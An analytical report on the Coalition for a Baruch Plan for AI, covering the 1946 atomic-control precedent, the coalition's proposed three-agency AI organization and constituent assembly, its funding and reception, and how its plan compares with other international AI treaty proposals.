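# The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI: its reception, and how its plan compares with other AI treaty proposals

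## What is the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, and what does it want?

The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI is a small international campaign for a binding treaty that would put the most dangerous artificial intelligence under the control of a single global organization. The proposed treaty is modeled on the Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for the control of atomic energy. Rufo Guerreschi, an activist and technology entrepreneur who works between Rome and Zurich, convened the coalition in 2024 and still leads it. It is legally an Italian nonprofit, with ten member organizations, one full-time director and no office. Guerreschi argues that a treaty is needed because people could lose control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, and because AI could leave wealth and power in very few hands.

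### The plan of 1946

At the start of 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and its officials did not expect the monopoly to last. A committee under Dean Acheson of the State Department and its board of consultants recommended an international authority with a worldwide monopoly over most of the atomic field. The consultants, headed by David Lilienthal and guided by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, left out enforcement because they did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*. Bernard Baruch, the 75-year-old financier whom President Truman chose to present the American position, added enforcement to the plan.

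Baruch's speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity potentially dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect all the others. Its control would begin with uranium and thorium in the ground, and it alone could do research on atomic explosives. Baruch preferred ownership to inspection alone because, if nobody else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, seeing anyone else run one would be a warning, and inspectors would not have to argue about its purpose. The Authority also had to lead the world in atomic knowledge, since otherwise it might not recognize misuse.

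Baruch himself added the provision for punishment. Under the UN Charter, any of the five great powers could veto a penalty in the Security Council. Baruch wanted to remove that veto, but only for countries that broke their atomic promises. Inspection and control would come into force in stages. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over its remaining know-how only once the controls and inspections worked and punishments were in place.

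Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for a committee of the US House of Representatives, he wanted to ban the production and use of atomic weapons first, destroy existing bombs within three months, and set up a system of supervision afterwards, while keeping the veto. The Soviet position later shifted slightly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* summarizes documents from Stalin's files showing that in November 1946 he approved an offer of permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council's system.

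On 31 December the commission adopted a report based largely on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet government said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb, so a contemporary press account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* was too hopeful in calling the veto over punishments the only major point of difference. In the summer of 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving the commission's reports, and it had exploded a nuclear device by the time the General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949.

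### How the coalition began

Guerreschi worked on secure communications before he turned to AI. In 2014 he founded the Trustless Computing Association, which ran conferences on digital security and promoted an intergovernmental body to certify trustworthy computer systems. The association began working on AI in March 2023 with its Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. That same month Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested a global assembly on AI modelled on the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. Many commentators thought Altman disingenuous. *Towards an Open Transnational Constitutional Convention for AI and Digital Communications* (2023), a post on Guerreschi's site that October, treated the suggestion as sincere and likened it to Baruch's plan. Both parts of the later campaign, a strong global authority and a convention to create it, therefore predated the coalition.

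The coalition's own documents give different dates for its start. The Trustless Computing Association's *Partners* gives 1 July 2024, the date of its founding. Guerreschi's *Announcement of the Coalition for a Baruch Plan of AI* presented the coalition as the new vehicle for the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative. The formal public launch followed on 18 December 2024, the date given a month later in Guerreschi's *Introducing the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI* (2025). Guerreschi's funding application, *Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI*, mentions an announcement in September 2024 and puts the launch on 18 December 2025. The year is almost certainly an error, since the application refers to "President-Elect Trump" and so dates from before 20 January 2025.

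Six partners founded the coalition, including Guerreschi's own association. The World Federalist Movement has campaigned for democratic world institutions since 1947 and convened the network of NGOs behind the International Criminal Court. The coalition now lists the movement's working group on AI as the member, rather than the movement itself. PauseAI, a volunteer-based protest and advocacy group, confirmed in a notice to its community, *CBPAI*, that it had joined. The European Center for Peace and Development is a teaching and research institution linked to the UN's University for Peace.

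The other two were less established. AITreaty.org began as an open letter for an AI treaty, and the Trustless Computing Association described it as an initiative that still hoped to become an NGO. The association called the International Congress for the Governance of AI "dormant". The congress's founder, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, also sat on the association's board. So three of the six members were established organizations from outside Guerreschi's circle. The coalition had grown to ten members by the time of the funding application.

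### The organization it wants

The coalition proposes one intergovernmental organization with three agencies. The design comes from the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, which offered it in 2024 as a proof of concept for governments to rework.

An AI Safety Agency would set worldwide standards and enforce a ban on dangerous AI, covering research, training and deployment. In April 2024, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Submittal to Future of Life Institute's "Call for proposed designs"* proposed that the new organization decide what counts as dangerous by writing and regularly updating a measurable definition of "safe AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The definition would set an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, because proving perfect safety may be impossible. Baruch had made a similar provision for atomic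 energy, where he expected new discoveries to shift the line between dangerous and harmless activities.

The second body, a Global Public Benefit AI Lab, corresponds to Baruch's demand that the controlling authority also lead the field. States and technology companies would own it jointly and aim to lead, or share the lead, in AI that humans can control. It would be funded mostly through project finance, in which investors are repaid from the project's future income, supported by advance licences and purchase commitments from member states and firms. The profits would go to member states and directly to their citizens. The founders wanted a supply chain in which the Lab and the AI superpowers would depend on each other, and did not expect the Lab to make all its own chips and equipment.

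In the spring of 2024, the initiative put the cost of the Lab at $15 billion or more. By the winter, Guerreschi was asking for several hundred billion, without giving a breakdown. A group of middle-sized states might finance a $15 billion laboratory, but it is hard to see who would pay several hundred billion if neither the United States nor China contributed.

The IT Security Agency has no counterpart in the 1946 plan and grew out of the association's older certification project. It would develop and certify systems for confidential and diplomatic communications, for social media and other critical infrastructure, and for the components that keep advanced AI under control. Even governments that distrust each other could then trust the equipment they use for negotiation and supervision.

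The plan's emphasis has also shifted toward preventing superintelligence. In the April 2024 submission, the new organization was to build and share the most capable safe AGI, perhaps keeping exclusive control of one or a few "root" systems. By 2026, Guerreschi held that no treaty was worth having unless it reliably prevented superintelligence. The two aims are compatible if the Lab stops short of building superintelligence.

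### The constituent assembly

Guerreschi blames the Baruch Plan's failure on how governments negotiated it. In *Keynote of Rufo Guerreschi at the Harnessing AI Risk Pre-Summit*, Guerreschi (2024) said that the plan would have amounted to a "federal and democratic world government" and that the vetoes of the five great powers defeated it. Both claims are overstated. Baruch asked for an end to the veto in only one field, and four of the five powers voted for the report. But his point about the method still holds, because the process needed every great power's consent and one refusal was enough to end it.

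His alternative is a constituent assembly, a time-limited convention of states that drafts the charter of a new organization. The American precedent began in 1786, when two states invited three others to a meeting at Annapolis. That led to the Constitutional Convention of 1787, where delegations settled the text by majority vote. Only nine of the thirteen states had to ratify the constitution.

For AI, the process would begin with NGOs and experts recruiting a small group of states, as few as seven, from different parts of the world. At summits in Geneva, these states would agree on the assembly's mandate and the rules for electing it. To encourage states to go first, early members would get temporary economic and voting advantages, including a favoured place in the Lab. All other states could then join. Citizens of the participating countries would directly elect 20 percent of the delegates,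 and a random draw would select another 5 percent. The assembly would negotiate over a single draft and decide by majority or supermajority, so no single member could block it. Periodic reviews would reopen the charter after its adoption, and the resulting organization would seek a place in the UN system while keeping its independence.

The initiative proposed to weight states' votes mainly by population and GDP, on the ground that some three billion people cannot read or have no internet access. The weight of GDP would fall to zero as that gap closed. Illiteracy may be a reason for caution about weighting votes by population, but it is a weak argument for using GDP. In January 2025 Guerreschi gave a more direct reason, "geopolitical realism", by which the United States, China and other powerful states would get more say in the drafting and a larger share of the benefits.

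The extra voting weight for AI superpowers was never settled. The April 2024 submission offered them substantially more weight, while the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative's *Can a global version of the 1786 Annapolis Convention* referred to equal terms or a moderate advantage. A firmer rule allowed the United States and China to apply at any stage, but kept either country's membership suspended until the other joined.

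*Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* concedes that the safety goals require both superpowers. It argues that until both join, smaller states would still gain industrial AI of their own and a stronger position in negotiations. Those benefits are a reason to form a group of middle powers, but such a group would not stop a laboratory in California or Beijing.

### From seven states to two men

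In January 2025 Guerreschi still believed that the world could not rely on the United States and China to define the treaty, even in the best case. He argued that outsiders could not judge progress until the two published a text, and that other states would refuse to obey strict bans they had no part in writing. But he was already courting both leaders. The funding application from the same winter listed persuading heads of state, especially those of China and the United States, as the first goal and assembling a critical mass of smaller states as the second. By then the founding summit in Geneva had been postponed from June 2024 to November and then to spring 2025.

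During 2025 the first track displaced the second. Around the turn of the year the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI reported to its donors "a major strategic pivot from broad state engagement to targeted influencer persuasion". By February 2026 Guerreschi was telling readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who work on AI risk, that it was "all in the hands of two men", Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. He argued that even a perfect treaty among a hundred nations would achieve nothing without the United States and China, and that the two leaders must lead a treaty together because neither would join one led by somebody else. Since Xi had repeatedly called for global governance of AI, Guerreschi concluded that Trump was the person to persuade.

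This approach reflects the need for the superpowers' support better than the Geneva plan did, but it gives up much of the assembly's purpose. Guerreschi had wanted a process that no single government could block, and the new one fails if either man declines. It also doesn't answer his earlier objection that other states will resist rules they did not help to write. He still promises a better treaty-making model than that of 1946, with safeguards against a global authoritarian regime, but his 2026 appeal doesn't mention the seven founding states or the elected delegates.

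The campaign calls its new approach the Deal of the Century. The coalition first looks for "introducers", such as advisers and laboratory staff, who have access to someone Trump might listen to. Through them it hopes to reach about a dozen influential figures. Its lists have included Vice President JD Vance, the political strategist Steve Bannon, Elon Musk, the investor Peter Thiel, Altman and Pope Leo XIV. A 356-page Strategic Memo profiles the beliefs and interests of the main targets, and the coalition writes each of them a letter tailored to their profile.

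In early 2026, the Coalition planned to win over three or four of these figures, who would then make a coordinated private pitch to Trump before a summit with Xi expected in April. In the comments under *Persuading Trump of a Proper US-China-Led AI Treaty*, Guerreschi wrote that just two, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, would be enough to bring in the rest.

The coalition appeals to Trump's interests by promising lasting American economic leadership, a check on Chinese dominance, safety for his family and a place in history. It also emphasizes the coincidence that Baruch gave his speech on the day Trump was born. The coalition's *The ASI Race* proposed that a symposium planned for Rome in June 2026 discuss a treaty process led by Washington and "anchored by the Vatican's moral authority".

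After the April summit, the coalition published an open letter to Trump in May. It held a first roundtable in Washington in September, then reorganized its work there as private consultations on what a treaty led by the United States and China should contain. In late 2026, it described the problem as "Trump is the bottleneck."

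## How has the campaign been received, and how far has it reached?

By late 2026 the coalition had two main funders, ten member organizations and a long list of private contacts, but little public support. In his progress updates, Guerreschi doesn't report public backing for the plan from any government, legislator or influential person the campaign has targeted. Most of the evidence about the campaign comes from these updates, which he posts for donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding website.

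### Money

In his first Manifund appeal, in the winter of 2024–25, Guerreschi asked for one full-time salary and about $400 a month for digital services, but raised nothing. In February 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave the coalition $60,000. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs a training program for AI safety researchers, gave another $10,000 through Manifund in October. These two grants make up the $70,000 that Guerreschi reported in late 2026 as the campaign's total.

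That total leaves out $45,000 that, by his own account in mid-2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund had just awarded. With this award, the grants come to $115,000. He gave the $70,000 figure under a heading about what the money had bought so far, so he may have been counting only what he had already spent. The fund did not expect to announce the results of its main 2026 round until September, so the $45,000 may have been an advance, which the fund pays to some applicants before a round ends.

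| When | What the coalition sought | Grants it reported |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | One salary and running costs | None |
| February 2025 | – | $60,000 |
| September–October 2025 | $60,000 to survive, $100,000–500,000 for a full campaign | $10,000 |
| Early 2026 | $150,000–400,000, then $100,000–400,000 | None |
| Mid-2026 | Perhaps $500,000–1 million | $45,000 |
| Late 2026 | $30,000 for 90 days, about $800,000 for 18 months | – |

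In September 2025 Guerreschi warned that the coalition would shut down unless it received $60,000 by the 25th. Kidd's $10,000 was the only grant he reported that autumn, but the campaign continued. It spends about $7,500 a month, so $115,000 would last about fifteen months. The first grant came nearly two years ago, so Guerreschi must have spent less at times or found smaller donations. He has written of "recurrent and extended funding gaps", and in mid-2026 he complained that fundraising and overhead took up far too much of his time. The $800,000 he now wants would let the campaign spend about $44,000 a month, almost six times its present budget.

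The coalition's grants are small by the standards of its main funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nearly ninety awards from a $34.33 million round, only eight of them for $60,000 or less. The coalition is not listed, but the list is incomplete and the February grant may have come from outside the round. The fund's process is designed to favor projects that at least one evaluator is excited about over projects that every evaluator likes. If the coalition's grants came through that process, they show that someone with money to allocate took the plan seriously, but they don't amount to a general endorsement.

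Kidd's reasons are harder to judge. When Manifund's Austin Chen approved the grant and asked for context, Kidd promised to share more the next day. A year later, Guerreschi was still asking for the write-up and told Kidd it would be "the most useful thing on this page".

### Members, advisers and famous names

In his first funding appeal, Guerreschi listed the early members who had each volunteered at least 20 hours, and their hours add up to about 1,800. He had contributed 750 himself. Joep Meindertsma, the leader of PauseAI, had given 130, and Robert Whitfield, who chairs the World Federalist Movement's working group on AI, had given 60.

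There is less evidence that the members have been involved since then. In its account of the World Federalist Movement's recent AI work, WFM-IGP's *Annual Report 2025* covers a UN dialogue on AI governance and a Council of Europe convention, and names another alliance the working group belongs to, the ImPACT Coalition on AI and Cyber Technology. It doesn't mention Guerreschi's coalition there or in its list of networks. The working group's page, WFM-IGP's *Transnational Working Group on the Global Governance of AI*, omits the coalition too, but the text seems to date from a UN consultation in 2023, before the coalition existed. The annual report is better evidence that the coalition is not a priority for the movement, though it doesn't show that the working group has left.

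PauseAI's confirmation that it had joined also dates from the coalition's early days. When PauseAI told its community, it was seeking volunteers to set up the coalition's website and social media accounts, most of which did not yet exist. The notice is good evidence that PauseAI was a member at the start, but it doesn't show what PauseAI does for the coalition now.

The headline figure of ten NGOs should be discounted somewhat for another reason. When Guerreschi described the membership in February 2026, he named five organizations, including the dormant International Congress for the Governance of AI and AITreaty.org. Hundreds of experts signed AITreaty.org's open letter, but they did not join the coalition by doing so.

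The coalition also has more than 40 advisers and contributors, whom Guerreschi describes by their ties to institutions such as the US National Security Agency (NSA), the World Economic Forum and Princeton. Four of the seven positions he lists are former or emeritus posts, including former chief cryptologist of the NSA and former chief economist of the Forum. The advisers' experience may well improve the coalition's work, but retired officials speak only for themselves, and the institutions have not endorsed the campaign.

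Guerreschi says that the best-known people he cites are not members. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested the Baruch Plan as a model in May 2023, according to The Economist, and Tallinn did so on a podcast that December. Both spoke before the coalition existed. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called the plan "an important avenue to explore" in July 2024. Guerreschi also names Ian Hogarth of the UK's AI Safety Institute and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as people who have referred to it. Their remarks show that serious people find the comparison with 1946 useful, but they do not amount to support for a global organization with three agencies, let alone for a campaign to persuade Trump. Tallinn comes closest to backing the coalition, since his money reaches it through the fund.

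### Forums and the press

The campaign has mostly met with indifference online. In January 2025 Guerreschi introduced the coalition on LessWrong, a discussion site with many readers who work on AI risk. The post received a net vote score of 11 and no comments. His appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025 scored −11, also with no comments. A second post there in February 2026 scored 1 and had no comments, and Guerreschi's profile on the forum showed an overall score of −9.

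These numbers show that the coalition had not won over two communities that were already worried about AI and might have been receptive to a plan of this kind. They are weak evidence of what readers thought of the treaty itself, because few people voted, judging by the size of the scores, and nobody left a comment to explain. Guerreschi wrote the September appeal as a sales pitch in the forum's own jargon, with rows of check marks and an expected value he called "essentially infinite", so readers may have disliked the pitch, the plan or both.

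The coalition appears to have received no independent press coverage. The available material is Guerreschi's own writing and interviews with him. His *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence*, published on the news site Other News in mid-2024, argued for a "Baruch Plan for AI". In a video interview of about 100 minutes, listed as Lifeboat Foundation's *Why a global federation might be needed to manage AI*, he explained the 1946 plan and the constituent assembly, and responded to fears of a global dictatorship. Such a long interview helps people who are already curious, but it is not a journalistic check of the campaign's claims.

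Another writer made a very similar appeal to Trump without mentioning the coalition. In RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century?* (July 2025), the AI safety researcher Jason Hausenloy urged the president to make a deal with China to prevent superintelligence. Like Guerreschi, Hausenloy appealed to Trump's hopes for a Nobel Peace Prize, but he proposed a narrower bargain, which the United States could enforce by threatening cyberattacks on data centers that broke the rules. The article suggests that others can make the case without the coalition. Guerreschi claimed two months later that no organization was targeting Trump's inner circle on AI, but this is a weaker argument for funding the coalition if individual writers can do the same work, and the coalition has to show what its organization adds.

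### The campaign's own results

The achievement Guerreschi cites most often is a tour of the San Francisco Bay Area and Washington in October 2025, but his accounts of it differ. In one update, he counted more than 26 meetings with staff at AI laboratories and more than 16 people in Washington with links to policymakers. In the next update, about a month later, he counted more than 85 contacts, including 23 laboratory officials and 18 "engagements" with the national security establishment. Later, in a reply to a reader on LessWrong, he described the 85 contacts as meetings and gave the national security figure as eight contacts plus four intelligence officials.

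Some of these differences may arise because some figures count meetings and others count people. But the laboratory and security figures in the fullest account add up to only 41, which leaves more than half of the 85 unexplained. Guerreschi had expected only 15 to 20 contacts, so the tour probably exceeded his plans. However, anyone who agreed to talk can count as a contact. Guerreschi also hand-delivered letters to staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but accepting a letter does not imply agreement with it.

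He also reports progress toward reaching the people at the top. After the tour he claimed "direct introducer pathways" to two of ten primary targets, and by the autumn of 2026 "working channels" to four of twelve. He has not publicly said who the four are or what counts as a working channel, which could be a regular exchange with a target's chief of staff or an acquaintance's promise to pass on a memo. The figure may reflect real progress, but outsiders can't tell how much.

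For 2026, Guerreschi planned more than 150 meetings with potential introducers, more than 30 direct engagements with influential figures or their senior staff, and five to eight substantive meetings with the figures themselves. His update that autumn gave no count for any of these. He also planned a second tour for March and April, before and around the expected summit between Trump and Xi. Neither of his later updates mentions the tour or the June symposium in Rome, for which in March the Coalition still had only a tentative date and a partner "to be confirmed".

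The new edition of the Strategic Memo is also late. Guerreschi first promised version 3.0 for the end of January 2026, then for mid-February. He published version 2.9 in August, and version 3.0 was still a draft in autumn. The delays are understandable given that the coalition has one full-time director and little money, but they suggest that its plans require a much larger staff than it has.

The campaign's clearest step forward was the roundtable in Washington in September 2026. That summer, Guerreschi had hoped to find a local co-host and attract officials from the State Department, the Commerce Department or the White House science office. He also said the $45,000 award was too little to host the event decently. When he reported on the roundtable, he named no co-host or participants, so it is unclear whether any officials came. The consultations that followed were confidential. This may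 help them, since officials speak more freely in private, but it also means the coalition cannot cite them as public evidence of support.

### Can this team persuade Trump?

The most substantial criticism of the campaign came from LessWrong readers responding to Guerreschi's February 2026 appeal. One thought the strategy would fail and that the coalition should instead use its influence to help remove Trump from office. The reader argued that Trump had rejected treaties and cooperation and would probably continue to do so. The reader also accused the administration of letting companies such as OpenAI buy the AI policy they want, which would leave a small nonprofit with nothing to offer in exchange, even if its argument was good.

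Guerreschi replied that removing Trump was very unlikely and that Trump responds to incentives other than money. He pointed to a document with 22 reasons why Trump might be persuaded. The critic objected that many of the reasons presented evidence against a treaty as evidence for one. For example, the document cited Trump's approval rating of around 36 percent as a reason to expect a dramatic achievement. The critic compared this to betting on a gambler who is deep in debt because he really needs to win, arguing that needing success doesn't make good decisions more likely and that surprises usually don't happen.

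Guerreschi answered that low ratings make Trump more open to a good plan from people he trusts, even if he accepts it out of vanity. An unpopular president does have more reason to look for a new success, but a treaty restricting American companies is a strange choice when easier successes are available. The critic's argument from Trump's record is stronger, though Trump could still change course. Guerreschi also said that if Trump did leave office, Vance would take over and the plan would be "even more valid". This is hard to reconcile with his claim in the original post that everything depended on Trump and Xi.

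A friendlier reader liked the idea, thought it might be among the most under-resourced causes in AI safety, and planned to donate, but had a different concern. Persuading powerful people takes a particular talent, and the reader feared that the coalition's team was "odd and not-well-connected".

In reply, Guerreschi said he grew up wealthy in Italy, came second in a national golf championship, and spent twenty summers on Sardinia's Emerald Coast and several years in Miami Beach. He also said he had personal contacts near Trump's Mar-a-Lago home in Florida, a network in the Vatican, and a direct relationship with the head of policy at a leading AI laboratory. He offered to share more in confidence and insisted that the coalition lacked staff rather than access.

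His social background is weak evidence that he can change the minds of rich and powerful people, though it may help him feel at ease with them. His contacts matter more, but most of them are confidential. His explanation could be right, since one full-time director can't follow up dozens of introductions. It is untested because the coalition has never had the money to hire the two or three extra staff he wants.

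### The odds of success

In September 2025, Guerreschi estimated that the campaign had a 5–15 percent chance of influencing Trump "with proper execution", and that Trump, once influenced, would have a 10–30 percent chance of success. From these estimates he derived an overall chance of 1–3 percent.

Multiplying the figures gives a wider range than Guerreschi's, from 0.5 percent (0.05 × 0.10) to 4.5 percent (0.15 × 0.30). His error makes the estimate look more precise than his assumptions allow, but it doesn't inflate the central figure, since the midpoints multiply to 2 percent, the middle of his range. He gave no derivation for either of the original ranges, and the result can't be more reliable than they are.

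More importantly, the calculation omits several necessary conditions. "Proper execution" was to cost $100,000 to $500,000, which the coalition did not raise, so the first figure should include the chance of raising it. Guerreschi assumed that Xi would follow if Trump moved. The two governments would then have to agree on a text strong enough to stop superintelligence, the US Senate would have to approve it by a two-thirds vote if it were a formal treaty, and other countries and companies would have to comply. Perhaps he meant Trump's "success" to include all of this, but then 10–30 percent looks generous. If "success" means only that Trump gets Xi to the table, and each of four later steps has an even chance, the central estimate falls from 2 percent to about 0.1 percent.

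The estimate also attributes the whole result to the coalition. If Trump made a deal because of his own advisers, the voters or an AI disaster, the campaign might have made no difference. The estimate also counts only the benefits of success, which leaves out the possibility of a bad treaty. By Guerreschi's own standard, a good treaty would have to prevent superintelligence, prevent serious misuse, and reduce the concentration of power and wealth.

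Guerreschi anticipated some doubt and argued that even a 0.1 percent chance of success would make the campaign a better use of money than almost any other, because the stakes include human extinction. But he had given more traditional advocacy the same 0.1 percent chance and called its expected value "near zero", which is inconsistent because both aim to prevent the same catastrophe. The remaining difference is cost. He estimated that traditional advocacy would cost $10 million to $100 million, at least twenty times as much as his own campaign. The lower cost would be a real advantage if the two had similar chances of success, which his estimate needed to establish.

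## How does its plan compare with other calls for international AI institutions?

Other proposals include nearly everything the coalition wants a global organization to do. Other campaigners, and in some cases public officials, have called for an inspectorate, a joint laboratory or a ban on superintelligence. The coalition would combine an inspectorate, a laboratory and a security agency in one organization, but other plans combine bodies in similar ways. The coalition's plan stands out for how it would make the treaty, through a constituent assembly that no single government could block. The coalition has emphasized that idea much less since it turned to persuading Trump.

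### An IAEA for AI

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites to check that governments are not diverting material to weapons. Under the OpenAI proposal, companies would continue to build AI systems, but an international agency would inspect projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. Baruch rejected relying on inspection alone in 1946, so an IAEA for AI would be weaker than the institution proposed in the plan that gave the coalition its name.

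UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea that June, but pointed out that only member states could create such an agency. In response, the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative proposed its assembly as the way for member states to create one.

On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year and to set up independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to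 check their risks. He also wanted AI companies to face the same accountability as the makers of aircraft, medicines and nuclear technology, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

Guterres holds a higher office than any other advocate of an international framework, but his request is one of the least specific. In Xinhua's accounts, he did not mention a ban on superintelligence, a joint laboratory or a new agency. He wanted governments to build on two existing UN bodies, a global dialogue that gives every country a voice and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will be in office for nearly all of the year he set.

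The coalition's original plan also offered smaller states a share in its Lab, and the Barbados summit suggests there is demand for something similar. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, Xinhua reported, and the host, Prime Minister Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

### A CERN for AI

A CERN for AI would pool public money for AI research, as CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, does for machines few countries would pay for alone. The European Union has taken the idea furthest. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", very large computing centers, and likened the partnership behind them to a CERN for AI. That November it launched a pilot of RAISE, a virtual institute meant to give European scientists computing power, data and money for AI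 research.

These programs have public funding, which most of the other proposals lack. However, they are meant to help Europe compete, and they do not limit what anyone else may build. The gigafactory fund is somewhat larger than the $15 billion that the Harnessing AI Risk Initiative first wanted for its Lab. This suggests that a group of rich states could finance a laboratory of that size, but not that they would also accept a global ban.

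### A laboratory with a monopoly

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to train advanced AI. Everyone else would have to stay below a limit on the arithmetic used to train a model, with a suggested limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP). Cloud computing companies would block larger training runs, and member countries would refuse to export advanced chips to countries that stayed outside or broke the rules.

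The laboratory would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and look for designs that it could prove safe. It would build more capable systems only if it succeeded. All members would share the benefits, but a much smaller group might have to do the research for security reasons, perhaps in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues expected the process to start with national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries, and left open whether governments would agree.

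The first version of Guerreschi's plan was close to this. In *Harnessing AI Risk* (2023), he proposed three separate organizations: a laboratory that would seek "global supremacy" in safe AI, an "IAEA for AI" that would ban dangerous development outside it, and a body for secure communications. By 2024 he had merged the three and softened the monopoly by allowing the Lab to share the lead with others and promising to protect private innovation.

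Andrea Miotti, who co-wrote the MAGIC proposal, developed the idea further. *Taking control* (2023), which he wrote with Akash Wasil, paired the laboratory with a worldwide limit on computing power so that its researchers would not have to race anyone. In 2024 Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, published *A Narrow Path*, which he wrote with Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport. The plan would prohibit superintelligence for 20 years and set up an international commission to make the rules, a joint laboratory to develop controllable AI and a tribunal to settle disputes.

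This is the rival plan most like the coalition's, with a tribunal in place of the security agency. The two groups also shared a member, Bilge, who gave the coalition 60 hours of volunteer work, according to Guerreschi's first funding application. ControlAI has had more political success. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its campaign for binding rules on the most powerful AI, though they were supporting regulation in general, not the three institutions.

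### PauseAI and the compute limits

PauseAI wants to stop the training of the most powerful general AI until developers can build it safely and under democratic control. An international agency would oversee the pause. PauseAI relies on public pressure, and no government has adopted its proposal. Its volunteers have protested in many countries since 2023, and in June 2025 they gathered outside Google DeepMind's London office to accuse the company of breaking a safety pledge. That August, sixty British politicians signed PauseAI's open letter about the alleged breach.

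PauseAI is a member of the coalition, so it is only partly a rival. Its protests and Guerreschi's private letters to AI lab staff could reinforce each other if public anger makes a company more willing to talk.

Bilge also links the coalition to AITreaty.org, whose 2023 open letter asked for limits on computing power, a CERN for AI safety and a commission to monitor compliance. His draft Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation adds figures for the computing limits. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), it would allow only a joint laboratory to train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

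The review also shows how widely campaigners disagree about the compute limit. PauseAI's is 10²⁵ FLOP, while Miotti and Wasil's draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* would set it at 10²¹, which is 10,000 times lower. Today's leading models exceed all of these limits, so adopting any of them would mean going back to smaller models or putting the largest ones under special control, not just slowing down.

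The coalition would define unsafe AI by its level of risk rather than by a computing threshold. This resembles a draft convention by Duncan Cass-Beggs and others, which would reserve models above a "tolerable" level of risk for a joint laboratory and prohibit those whose risk was "unacceptable". A definition based on risk is closer to what people worry about, and it would not go out of date when programmers got more from the same computing power. But it would be harder to verify, because inspectors can count chips but nobody yet knows how to measure catastrophic risk reliably. Scholefield and colleagues describe safety tests as an immature science that cannot certify a model as safe.

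Their own proposed treaty would not need a new global organization. A compute threshold would determine which models need close scrutiny, and a network of national AI safety institutes would audit the developers and could halt projects with unacceptable risks.

### Treaty drafts and short statements

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, has written a full treaty text with commentary, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the size of training runs and stops research leading toward superintelligence. Because the two governments don't trust each other, members would track AI chips and check how their owners use them. People could keep using today's safe applications.

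MIRI's researchers acknowledge in the full 2025 paper that the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections might expose secrets, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the draft in conference proceedings that July. They thought it would work technically if governments adopted it at once, but saw no political will to do so. A second draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies a 2025 book by two of the institute's leaders, who offer it as an illustration.

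In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its 2025 scenario of how AI might go wrong, published *AI 2040*, also called Plan A, a recommendation in the form of a story. It describes how decisive action by the US and Chinese governments could delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, calls a joint regulatory regime the plan's "linchpin".

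The two governments would verify a ban on runaway "intelligence explosions", in which AI rapidly improves itself. Life would still change very fast. According to a podcast introduction, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 percent of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Plan A's writers believe people can slow superintelligence but not prevent it. Guerreschi demands a treaty that reliably prevents it, though in September 2025 he left room for building it one day, given strong evidence that it would be safe. In practice, they disagree about how long to wait and who decides that the evidence is good enough.

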